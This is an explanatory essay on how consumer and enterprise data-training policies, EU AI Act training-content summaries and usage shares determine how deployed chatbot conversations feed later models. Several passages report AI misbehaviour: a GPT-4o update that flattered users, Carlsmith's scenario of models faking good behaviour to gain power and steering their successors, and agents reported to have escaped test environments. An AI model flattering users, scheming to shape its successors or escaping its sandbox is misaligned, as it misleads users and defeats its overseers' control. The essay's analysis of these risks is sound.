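# Consumer and Enterprise Training Policies and the Loop from Deployment to Later AI Models

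## How one model version's use can shape the next

Many companies that build large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding tools, train new versions partly on records of how people used earlier ones. Microsoft's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026), the announcement of a coding model, sums up the practice as "ship, learn, improve, repeat". In this deployment loop, the use of one version affects the training of a later version, whose use then affects the next.

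Most of these companies treat consumer and business customers differently. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes the usual arrangement. OpenAI may train on consumer use unless the user switches the setting off (default-on training). Consumer use means use through individual accounts, free or paid, including coding agents run from those accounts. By default, OpenAI does not train on business use, which is use under commercial terms through enterprise, team, government and education plans or the API (the interface through which a developer's software calls a company's model). This arrangement could cut the deployment loop, narrow it, or leave it much as it was, depending on how many conversations fall into each group and what a training run does with the ones it includes.

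### Where deployment data enters training

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, a developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts tokens well across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue almost any document but is an unreliable assistant. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of good responses and trains the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model that the developer has trained to score outputs.

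OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last two stages of training, together called post-training, for GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The example responses used in training came from people or existing models, and the reward signals covered, among other things, whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users. Post-training still follows pre-training. For example, Anthropic describes pre-training and then substantial post-training for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released in September 2026.

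Data from deployment can enter pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It enters pre-training when people publish model-written text on the web and a crawler collects it. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-3.5, whose training data included web text from after the release of GPT-3. For fine-tuning, a developer can select good responses from the logs and use them as examples. In reinforcement learning, users' prompts can serve as the tasks on which the model practises, and users' reactions can contribute to the score its responses receive.

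*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no. The model says yes, then adds that water is wet, and the user objects that the instruction was yes or no only. The company stores the exchange, and software removes part of it before anyone trains on it. Anthropic, for example, detaches chats it has permission to use from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data, according to its *How do you use personal data in model training*.

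Then comes the training itself. Kleine Buening and colleagues split the exchange into the history x (which includes the latest request), the model's response y, and the user's follow-up o. They give the model the same request again with the follow-up attached, and compare how probable each token of the old response is with and without it:

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o) − log π(yᵢ | x)

Here π is the model's probability for the i-th token, given also the tokens before it. Conditioning on the complaint lowers the probability of the superfluous words after "yes", so Aᵢ is negative for them and the update makes them rarer. No one has to rate the responses. A later version trained this way is slightly more likely to stop after one word. New users then get fewer padded answers and complain about other things, and their complaints go into the next batch of logs.

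### What a log carries back

That exchange contained the user's prompts and context, the model's responses, and a user signal. A user signal is anything in a log that indicates whether the user approved of a response or whether it succeeded, such as a rating, an accepted edit, a rephrased request or a return visit. A company can use any one of these three without the others, and the effect on the next version depends a good deal on which it uses.

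Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026) describes training that drew mainly on users' prompts. The model runs in GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers. Microsoft took prompts and their associated context from consumer accounts whose holders had not opted out, then filtered out identifying information, images, traces of tool use, safety-sensitive content and anything that was not conversation. It used the remaining prompts as starting points for reinforcement learning and to train an internal reward model. The new model wrote its own responses to the prompts, and Microsoft did not use the logged responses as targets for fine-tuning, so a pipeline like this does not directly pass on the older model's verbal habits.

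One model version may influence the next indirectly. By the fifth turn of a conversation, the context in the usual sense includes the model's four earlier replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues define their x this way, but Microsoft's summary leaves unclear whether "associated context" includes those replies. In a coding session, the context can also include files that an earlier version wrote. People also presumably learn what a model does well and ask for more of it, so even the prompts alone partly reflect the model that received them.

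Responses carry more of the old version into the new one, because a developer who fine-tunes on them teaches the new version the old one's phrasing and mistakes along with its skills. Developers rarely use every response, though, and their selection also shapes the new version. Corrêa and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on only the successful responses is a form of reinforcement learning with an unstated reward. In REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, each response y to a task x moves the weights along R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x), the direction that makes y more probable, scaled by the reward R. If R is 1 for responses that users keep and 0 for those they discard, the discarded responses drop out of the sum, and the remaining update points the same way as ordinary fine-tuning on the kept ones. (Responses from earlier versions need reweighting, because the current model would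 have produced them at a different rate.) Users who share the answers that worked and delete the rest are therefore, in effect, writing part of a reward function that no developer has inspected.

User signals can convey a judgement of a model's output without any text. Besides ratings and complaints, Microsoft reports return visits and code survival, a measure of whether the model's code stays in use. It says the new coding model raised return visits by 9% and code survival by 4%. Visual Studio Code's *MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) says that model's predecessor will improve from "aggregated usage signals from consumer plans", while data from Copilot's business plans stay out of training. It is uncertain how much a model can learn from such signals. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tried to use what people say in their follow-ups, as well as whether they sound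 pleased. This helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

If a company's policy allows training on consumer conversations but not business ones, the company must still choose which prompts, responses or ratings to use from the consumer logs. A small number of responses or ratings may well affect the next version more than a large number of prompts.

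### Drift, incentive and the edge of the episode

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether models might fake good behaviour in training in order to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever natural unit the developers have decided to call an episode, such as a chat with a user. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training actually penalises a model for ignoring consequences. For a training run that lasts from January to July, that span is at most six months, and it may be much shorter. The two may not match. A good deal of thinking about safe training treats each conversation as a closed episode, in which no reward depends on later events and the model therefore gains nothing by influencing them. Carlsmith asks for close study of each training process, and for experiments, before anyone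 assumes that the intuitive and incentivized episodes are the same.

If a model's conduct in a chat changes what its successors learn, the chat has effects beyond that conversation. The implications depend on whether this causes unintended drift in later models or gives the current model an incentive to shape them.

Drift means that traits pass from one version to the next, or grow, without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless instance. A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The habit spread to answers that didn't use that personality, and OpenAI later found many such answers in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone knew the cause. OpenAI's explanation is that responses from training runs were reused in fine-tuning.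 Public use played no part in that process, so the case is evidence about only one part of the loop, the reuse of responses.

Training creates an incentive when it favours some conduct because of its effect on later versions, or on the data they will learn from. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes having such an incentive from merely having an effect, with news recommenders in mind. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can do better by improving its predictions or by making its audience easier to predict. Audiences shift under any recommender, and the paper examines when a learning algorithm starts to exploit that shift.

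Their clearest test is a game in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. Steady defection yields −½ a round and steady cooperation yields 0. An agent that learns only from present reward should still defect, and with plain training the agents did. The researchers then kept the rewards the same but added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents then often cooperated, because learners that had cooperated in earlier rounds tended to score better and so were copied. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, produced cooperation 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs without an outer loop. Rotating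 the learners among copies of the game, so that none could benefit from its own earlier cooperation, mostly removed the effect. Rotation did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where the outer loop had made users' interests change faster and further.

For language models, how a company reuses deployment data seems to matter more than whether it does. Suppose a company trains version n+1 once, on stored logs from version n. That process doesn't reward version n for how n+1 turns out, so behavior can drift between versions, but version n has no incentive to steer it. This changes when a company chooses between candidate models by how they fare with users. Before updating GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI tried the candidate with a small number of users. It launched the update because the ratings, preferences and usage patterns were good, although some expert testers felt that something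 was off. Selecting models this way adds an outer loop to training, which runs for as long as the trial does. Rewarding a model for return visits would likewise extend the incentivized episode to however long the company waits to see who comes back.

Carlsmith thinks outer loops may shape a model much more weakly than direct training updates do, and sets aside the vaguest of them, such as the tendency of self-propagating traits to become common. That view is probably right for a single launch decision among a few candidates, but it is less reassuring where a company turns long-run user behaviour into a reward and trains on it directly. Most of Carlsmith's report concerns another possibility, that a model has already acquired goals that extend beyond the episode. Such a model could try to influence its successors without any encouragement from training, and an open loop would give it a way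 to do so.

### Keeping some of the loop, or cutting it

The safety case for letting some use shape later models is that models fail in use in ways that earlier tests miss. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and wrote afterwards that real-world use helps it notice such subtle changes. It also traced the mentions of goblins partly through live traffic. The Nerdy option accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentions. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) says that chats from consenting users help it detect harmful content more accurately and flag fewer harmless conversations. Training on ordinary chats can also improve a model's general abilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 14,000 real conversations, and its score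 on a test of instruction-following rose from 83.9 to 85.0 with no loss on their other benchmarks, though the smaller Qwen3-4B got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts. These gains are modest, and the two OpenAI examples only required somebody to look at the traffic. A company could find a fault in its logs and write new training data to fix it. This would still be a deployment loop, because use would affect later training, but people would decide what to pass on.

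The case for cutting the loop starts from the concern that users' choices can act as a reward nobody designed. Corrêa and colleagues warn that these choices could work against the rewards a developer sets in safety training, and that biases in them might accumulate over the generations. OpenAI's flattering update is a mild example. It included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of a model's deployed outputs. Their proposed system learns from a fixed dataset. Even choosing between saved copies of it by their errors after deployment would break the rule, because that creates pressure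 to steer the world. The consequences of its predictions may still enter a larger dataset for a later training run, as ordinary observations. The rule therefore targets the incentive to steer, but some drift could still reach later models through that data. The design is also for a system that estimates the probability of statements, which differs from the assistants whose logs companies now collect.

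## What company terms and training disclosures say

Which conversations a company may train on depends first on its terms of service and privacy policy, though it need not use everything they permit. Since August 2025, EU law has also required developers to publish an account of what they trained on, including a section on user data. Readers can learn from these documents whose conversations may reach a later model, but very little about how much those conversations affect it.

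### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic and Google separate consumer from business use much as OpenAI does. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and a help page that OpenAI updated in October 2026. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) covers only the EU, where the company trains on people's exchanges with its assistant, Meta AI, and on adults' public posts and comments. Meta's notices to users link to an opt-out form, according to MLex's *Meta announces plan to train AI with public content in EU* (2025).

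| Company | Use it may train on | Default | How to opt out | What stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max, including the coding agent Claude Code and Claude for Chrome on those accounts | On unless the user turns it off, though Anthropic presents it as a choice | Privacy settings; incognito chats | Claude for Work, Government and Education; the API, including access through Amazon's and Google's clouds |
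| OpenAI | ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and other services for individuals | On unless the user turns it off | Data controls in ChatGPT; the privacy portal; temporary chats | ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces and the API, unless the organisation opts in |
| Google | Gemini Apps on personal accounts; unpaid use of the Gemini API outside the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK | Chats: used while the Keep Activity setting is on. Audio and live recordings: off | Keep Activity; temporary chats; for the API, a billing account | Business, education and public-sector plans of Google Workspace; paid use of the API |
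| Meta (EU) | Conversations with Meta AI; adults' public posts and comments | On unless the user objects | Opt-out form | Private posts and posts by minors, which the announced plan does not cover |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sort conversations by account type, regardless of subject. An accountant who pastes a client's figures into a personal Claude Pro account is a consumer under these terms, but would not be on the firm's plan. A programmer who runs Claude Code or Codex from a personal subscription is also a consumer, even if the code belongs to an employer. The business exclusion therefore keeps certain accounts out of training, but it doesn't exclude any particular kind of work.

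One reason for the split is legal. European data-protection law distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, who handles the data on the controller's instructions. Anthropic says it acts as a processor for its commercial customers, who are the controllers. Google similarly promises organisations that use Workspace, its office suite, to handle their data on their instructions, and its contract rules out training generative models on that data without their permission.

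A company needs its own legal ground to train on consumers' data. For ordinary Gemini chats in the EU and the UK, Google relies on "legitimate interests", which involves weighing the company's purpose against people's rights but does not require consent. Users who object can switch training off. For audio and live recordings, Google relies on consent and does not train on them until the user agrees.

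The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has begun to press developers on legitimate interests. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's account of the regulator's report, covers ten companies, including the four here. TLT's reading is that a broad interest such as "improving AI products" is unlikely to be enough without further justification. The regulator also objected to vague wording, for instance that training data "may incidentally include personal data", a phrase that appears on Anthropic's own help page. All ten companies have made changes or promised them, including revised privacy policies. If regulators went further and insisted on consent for ordinary chats, the eligible share would probably fall a good deal, because many people leave settings as they find them. (The eligible share is the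 fraction of all use that a company's terms and its users' settings allow it to train on.)

The terms place few limits on which parts of an eligible conversation a company may use. OpenAI lists prompts, responses, images and files. Anthropic uses the entire conversation but leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies it into the chat. Google also collects information from connected apps and the "thinking steps" that a model writes before it answers. Its human reviewers assess a subset of chats and suggest better responses, which Google uses to improve its models, so in those cases a person corrects the old version's answer before the new version is trained on it.

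Opting out also has limits. At OpenAI, it applies only to new conversations. OpenAI deletes a chat within 30 days of the user clearing it, except for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account, which could include chats already prepared for training. Google keeps chats that reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Its settings also do not control whether it turns chats into anonymised data for improving its services. Anthropic may still use conversations flagged for a safety review to train models for its safeguards team. Opting out still stops the main use of a person's chats for training, but some of their data may reach later models through these exceptions.

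Google's API terms depart from the usual promise to developers. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), Google uses prompts and responses from unpaid use, including in its testing site, AI Studio, to develop its products and machine-learning technologies. Human reviewers may read and annotate them. Google doesn't use prompts or responses from paid use to improve its products. Once a developer activates a billing account, the paid rules cover all of their API use, even within the free allowance. The paid rules also cover all use in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, an automated summary, describes the same division. Data from a start-up's unpaid prototype could therefore help train a later Gemini model, but data from its finished product would not if the product ran on paid access.

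### Anthropic's change in 2025

Anthropic was late to adopt training on user data by default. Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the switch in August 2025. Until then, the company had trained on users' inputs and outputs only if they opted in, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025).

The new rules apply to Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code used with those accounts, but not to services under Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* records that the company moved the effective date from 28 September to 8 October 2025. After that, existing users had to choose whether to allow training before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic keeps new and resumed chats for five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days otherwise. Users kept their control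 over training when Anthropic changed the policy in January and July 2026.

Anthropic calls this giving users a choice, while Wheeler calls it an opt-out model, and both descriptions fit. Anthropic asks everyone, since existing users saw a pop-up window and new users choose during sign-up. On Wheeler's account, though, the company may train on a user's chats unless that user disables the setting. Anthropic would therefore count clicking through without changing anything as a choice, even though the user has not opted out. Wheeler's description is more useful for understanding the deployment loop, because people who click through become contributors.

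The longer retention period may matter as much as the default. If chats were deleted after 30 days, most training runs could use very few of them. Anthropic could use a chat from October 2025 that it keeps for five years to train any version until October 2030, unless the user deletes the chat first. One conversation can then influence several generations of models directly, as well as indirectly through what each generation passes on to the next.

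### What the companies told the EU

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The summary covers every stage of training, from pre-training to alignment and fine-tuning, but not documents that a model looks up while answering, unless the model is also trained on them. Providers must publish it by the day the model reaches the EU market. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, the deadline is August 2027.

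In the section on user data, the Commission asks two yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the company trained the model on data from users' interactions with "the AI model", such as user input and prompts. The second is whether it trained the model on user data from its other services or products. Companies that used such data describe the services in general terms and tick the kinds of data involved, such as text or images. The section doesn't cover customers' data for fine-tuning a model for a specific purpose, or data that users license to the company commercially, which belongs elsewhere in the form.

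Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 was trained on data from users' interactions with the model and with the company's other services. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports the same for Muse Spark. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company used data from its other services, naming ChatGPT and Codex, but not from interactions with the model. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, gives users' chats with Gemini Apps as an example of the data Google uses to train AI models.

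| Model | Reached the EU market | Latest training data | User data the company names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 23 July 2026 | July 2026 | Feedback, and chats and coding sessions that users allow it to use |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 6 August 2026 | Individuals' use of products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April 2026 | June 2026 | Services such as Facebook and Instagram |
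| Gemini 3 Pro family (Google) | November 2025 | January 2025, with possible later updates | Services such as Gemini Apps |

A yes on this form means that the company trained this particular model on user data, so it is stronger evidence than a privacy policy, which only reserves the right to train on chats. The descriptions beside the answers are less firm. OpenAI writes that it "may use" individuals' interactions to train its models, including GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic writes that chats and coding sessions "may be used". Both companies are more specific about the kinds of user data. OpenAI ticked text, images, video and audio, and Anthropic gave only text.

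### A loop across versions

OpenAI's two answers look odd together, since individuals use its models through ChatGPT and Codex, but the dates may explain them. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date for the training data, and it placed GPT-6 Astra on the EU market four weeks later, so the public can hardly have used the model before its training data was complete. The ChatGPT and Codex sessions that helped to train it almost certainly involved earlier models, presumably GPT-5.6 and its predecessors, which the same summary lists elsewhere as already on the market.

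If "the AI model" means GPT-6 Astra itself, "no" is the natural answer. The "yes" about other services then describes a deployment loop across versions, in which sessions with one model help train its successor. This is an inference from the dates and the named products, since OpenAI does not say it in the summary.

OpenAI may have understood the question differently, taking "the AI model" to mean direct access through the API and ChatGPT to be a separate service built on top. In that case, OpenAI would only have been repeating that it does not train on API use by default. The conclusion about versions would still hold, because it rests on the dates. Trials before launch are a more serious complication. OpenAI sometimes tests a candidate model on a small number of users, as it did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and those sessions would be interactions with the new model itself. If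 OpenAI ran such a trial of GPT-6 Astra, its "no" suggests that it did not train on those sessions, or did not count them.

The Commission's wording can be read in more than one way. The question refers to "the AI model" in the singular, and according to the Commission's notes, "the model" means each version when one summary covers several. Both points favour the narrow reading. But the introduction to the same section refers to interactions with the provider's "AI models and/or systems", and the Commission's *General FAQ* also uses the plural.

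Anthropic may therefore have answered "yes" about much the same practice for which OpenAI answered "no". Anthropic collected data for Claude Opus 5 up to July 2026 and released the model on 23 July. On the narrow reading, a "yes" means somebody must have used Opus 5 before its release, and Anthropic does mention data from employees' use of internal versions. On the broad reading, a customer's chat with any earlier Claude model would be enough. On either reading, the customer chats used to train Opus 5 were almost certainly with earlier Claude models.

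Muse Spark is different because its dates would allow a loop within a single version. Meta released the model in April 2026, and the second version of the summary gives June as the latest date for its data. Meta could therefore have kept training Muse Spark on people's conversations with it, but the dates don't prove that it did. Meta also crawled the web until June, so the later data may have come from there, and the "yes" about interactions with the model may, like Anthropic's, refer to older ones.

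Google uses one summary for several Gemini versions. Google gives a knowledge cut-off of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, ten months before its release, so any chats from before the cut-off were with older Gemini models. The summary also covers later models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are all based on Gemini 3 Pro. These inherit whatever Gemini 3 Pro learned from users, and Google may also have trained them on newer chats, some of which could have been with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, so any influence from earlier users had to reach it through its training data.

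The time between a conversation and the release of a model trained on it is harder to judge. It could be as short as four weeks if ChatGPT sessions were among the last data OpenAI collected. OpenAI's own web crawl ended around May 2026, so the August data came from something else. It may have come from user sessions, partners' datasets, model-written data or material that OpenAI commissioned from professionals.

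### How much, and which part

None of the four summaries gives the amount of user data, and the European Commission does not require it. Its notes call for "minimal information" on the subject and exempt companies from disclosing the exact mix of sources, partly to protect trade secrets. Companies report the total size of each kind of data by ticking one of three broad ranges. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all ticked the top range for text, which starts at 10 trillion tokens.

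That range is too broad to show how much of the text came from users. A company that trained on 11 trillion tokens would tick the same boxes whether users supplied one billion of them (about 0.01%) or one trillion (about 9%). In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future criticises the broad ranges. The group had proposed its own blueprint for the form and wanted precise figures for the size and composition of datasets.

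Even a token count would not show how strong the loop is, because that depends on the training weight (α), the fraction of a new version's effective training signal that comes from deployment data. A developer can put a large body of old chats into pre-training, where they are a small part of a huge mixture. It can also use a much smaller set of prompts as tasks in reinforcement learning, where they may do more to determine how the model behaves. α might well be larger in the second case, even though the user's share of the tokens would be smaller.

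A reader also cannot tell which part of the log a company used. A company can correctly answer "yes" whether it trained on prompts alone, on the older model's responses, or on data from users' reactions. As the previous section explained, these have quite different effects on the next version. Companies can be more specific, as Microsoft was about the prompts behind its coding model, but the summaries for Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, Muse Spark and the Gemini 3 Pro family contain no such detail. The public record for these models is equally compatible with a loop that carries mainly people's requests and with one in which each model learns to imitate the previous one.

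### Grades and enforcement

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has been collecting and grading the summaries. Its method comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Each summary gets one grade for transparency, which means that the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and another for usefulness, which depends on whether the people concerned can find and understand the information. According to *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), a good summary lets people understand the training process and act on what they learn.

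By December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Gemini 3 Pro received a C+ and a C, while Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark each received a C and a D+. Much smaller developers did better. Pleias received an A+ in both categories for two of its models, and the Swiss AI Initiative received an A and an A+ for its model Apertus.

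These grades give little information about user data in particular. The AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) breaks Meta's result down by section. The whole summary scored 54% for transparency and 49% for usefulness, but its section on user data scored 86% and 100%. In that section, Meta had answered yes twice and added a nine-word description that names Facebook and Instagram. The section on synthetic and other data scored 16% and 0%. The lab measures how well a company fills in the form, so a company can earn full marks for usefulness on user data without disclosing how much it used.

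The series also has gaps. The AI Accountability Lab lists 46 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, that need a summary on its preliminary analysis but for which it could find none. Anyone following user data from one version to the next soon reaches a version with no published answers. Some summaries also appeared late. Version 1 of Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family is dated 2 July 2026, more than seven months after the first model reached the EU market. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, by the three researchers behind the lab's method, had already accused large companies of dodging the rule in March 2026.

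The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. It can check whether a company has completed the form correctly and require corrections. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. Mondaq describes such requests as a preliminary step that can come before formal proceedings.

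The largest developers have faced questions about other matters. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in November that the office had asked them about outside testing and how they monitor models after release, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had replied, and the office was still analysing their answers. It had since sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that escaped their test environments, and Virkkunen said investigations were possible.

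The publicly known formal requests about training data went to companies with no detailed summary, but companies that did publish one may face scrutiny too. The AI Accountability Lab reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance with the rule on summaries. It also lists an August 2026 article from the news outlet Euractiv, under a headline about AI labs being at odds with the EU over "half-hearted data disclosures". Stricter enforcement could fill the gaps in the series, but figures that the current form does not request would require a new form. The European Commission has said only that it will review the current one where necessary.

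## How much use falls on each side of the line

Neither the companies' terms nor the EU summaries show how many conversations a company may train on. AI companies publish usage figures, mostly to show growth or to study the economy, but they rarely separate consumer accounts from business accounts. The split also depends heavily on whether we count users or tokens. In early 2026, business users made up about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but business use may well have accounted for more than half of the tokens OpenAI's models processed.

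### Users, messages and tokens

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI did not divide the paying users between consumer and business plans, as it had in February. The February figures were over 900 million weekly users, over 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Even if everyone who paid in December had been on a business plan, they would have been about 8% of weekly users.

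A count of users gives equal weight to someone who asks for one recipe a week and a programmer who keeps several agents running all day. It also misses most API use, because people who use another company's app built on OpenAI's models are not ChatGPT users. *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI has more than two million business customers, but a business can have five employees or 50,000.

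The available figures for Google and Anthropic are less detailed. TVN24's Polish report *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* says Google's Gemini app reached a billion monthly users in August 2026, but warns against comparing monthly with weekly counts. A monthly count includes people who opened the app only once in four weeks. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, but did not separate consumers from businesses.

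Messages are a better measure of how much material a company collects. OpenAI counted 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 but gives shares instead of totals. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so at the same rate per user, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.5 billion messages a day. The true figure could be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first.

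There is no comparable total for business messages. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that enterprise message volume on ChatGPT grew eightfold in a year, but the total can't be worked out from a growth rate alone. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) gives some sense of scale. It covers ChatGPT Enterprise but not personal accounts, the API or other plans. Its sample of 1,764 organisations, observed six months after each had adopted the product, contains 17.4 million messages, about as many as consumers sent every ten minutes in June 2025. The sample leaves out many organisations, so it can't establish the business share, but it suggests that businesses send a small minority of typed chat messages.

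Counting tokens gives a different split, because software can send a model far more text than people can type. OpenAI's API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute earlier in 2026, or about 21.6 trillion a day, according to AI Bloom Daily, a website summarising a company note. OpenAI has published no matching figure for consumer chat, so comparing the two requires an assumption about tokens per message. At the June 2025 rate of messages per user, 900 million weekly users would have sent about 3.4 billion messages a day. Consumer chat would then have been about 14% of the combined total at 1,000 tokens a message and about 44% at 5,000, counting any earlier turns the model had to reread. Adding ChatGPT's business plans would lower these shares, and adding Codex on personal accounts would raise them.

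Revenue is a poor substitute for any of these units. Business clients brought in 40% of OpenAI's revenue in July 2026, and the company expected that share to reach half by the end of the year, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). But they made up far less than 40% of its users, because most people use ChatGPT without paying. A subscriber also pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand, and prices can change when use doesn't. When OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% in July, it began earning a fifth as much from the same API traffic.

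Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in its latest reported quarter, compared with about $10 billion for OpenAI, even though Anthropic has far fewer customers. Most of Anthropic's income comes from customers who pay by consumption, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so revenue is a somewhat better guide to its use. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That suggests a large business side, but it doesn't measure what people do on Claude's free and flat-rate plans.

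### Estimating the eligible share

The eligible share is roughly the consumer share of use multiplied by the fraction that users have not opted out:

eligible share = consumer share × (1 − opt-out rate)

If half of all use is consumer use and 20% of that is opted out, the eligible share is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. This formula slightly understates the share when businesses choose to share data, or when a company trains on unpaid API use, as Google does outside Europe.

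OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published opt-out rates, and no regulator or survey seems to have measured them. OpenAI could calculate its own, since it can evidently identify users who have opted out of training. It excluded them from Signals, its data series on individual use, which draws on a random sample of 100,000 conversations a month. Signals therefore describes something close to the conversations that OpenAI may train on, which makes it more useful here than a sample of all users. It also excludes people who report being under 18.

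The rate probably differs between companies. Anthropic required existing users to make a choice in 2025, while a ChatGPT user has to find the setting. One would therefore expect more people to opt out at Anthropic, although its users may also trust the company more or click through without reading. Without data, a wide range is more honest than a single guess:

| Consumer share of use | 10% opted out | 20% opted out | 50% opted out | 80% opted out |
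|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (low estimate for OpenAI, by tokens) | 13% | 11% | 7% | 3% |
| 44% (high estimate for OpenAI, by tokens) | 40% | 35% | 22% | 9% |
| 50% (the example above) | 45% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 99% (ChatGPT, by weekly users) | 89% | 79% | 50% | 20% |

The opt-out rate in the formula is a fraction of use, which may differ from the fraction of users who opt out. Suppose 10% of users opt out, but they are professionals who each send five times as many messages as other users. Their opting out would remove about 36% of all messages. A survey of whether people had opted out would miss this unless it also measured how much they used the product.

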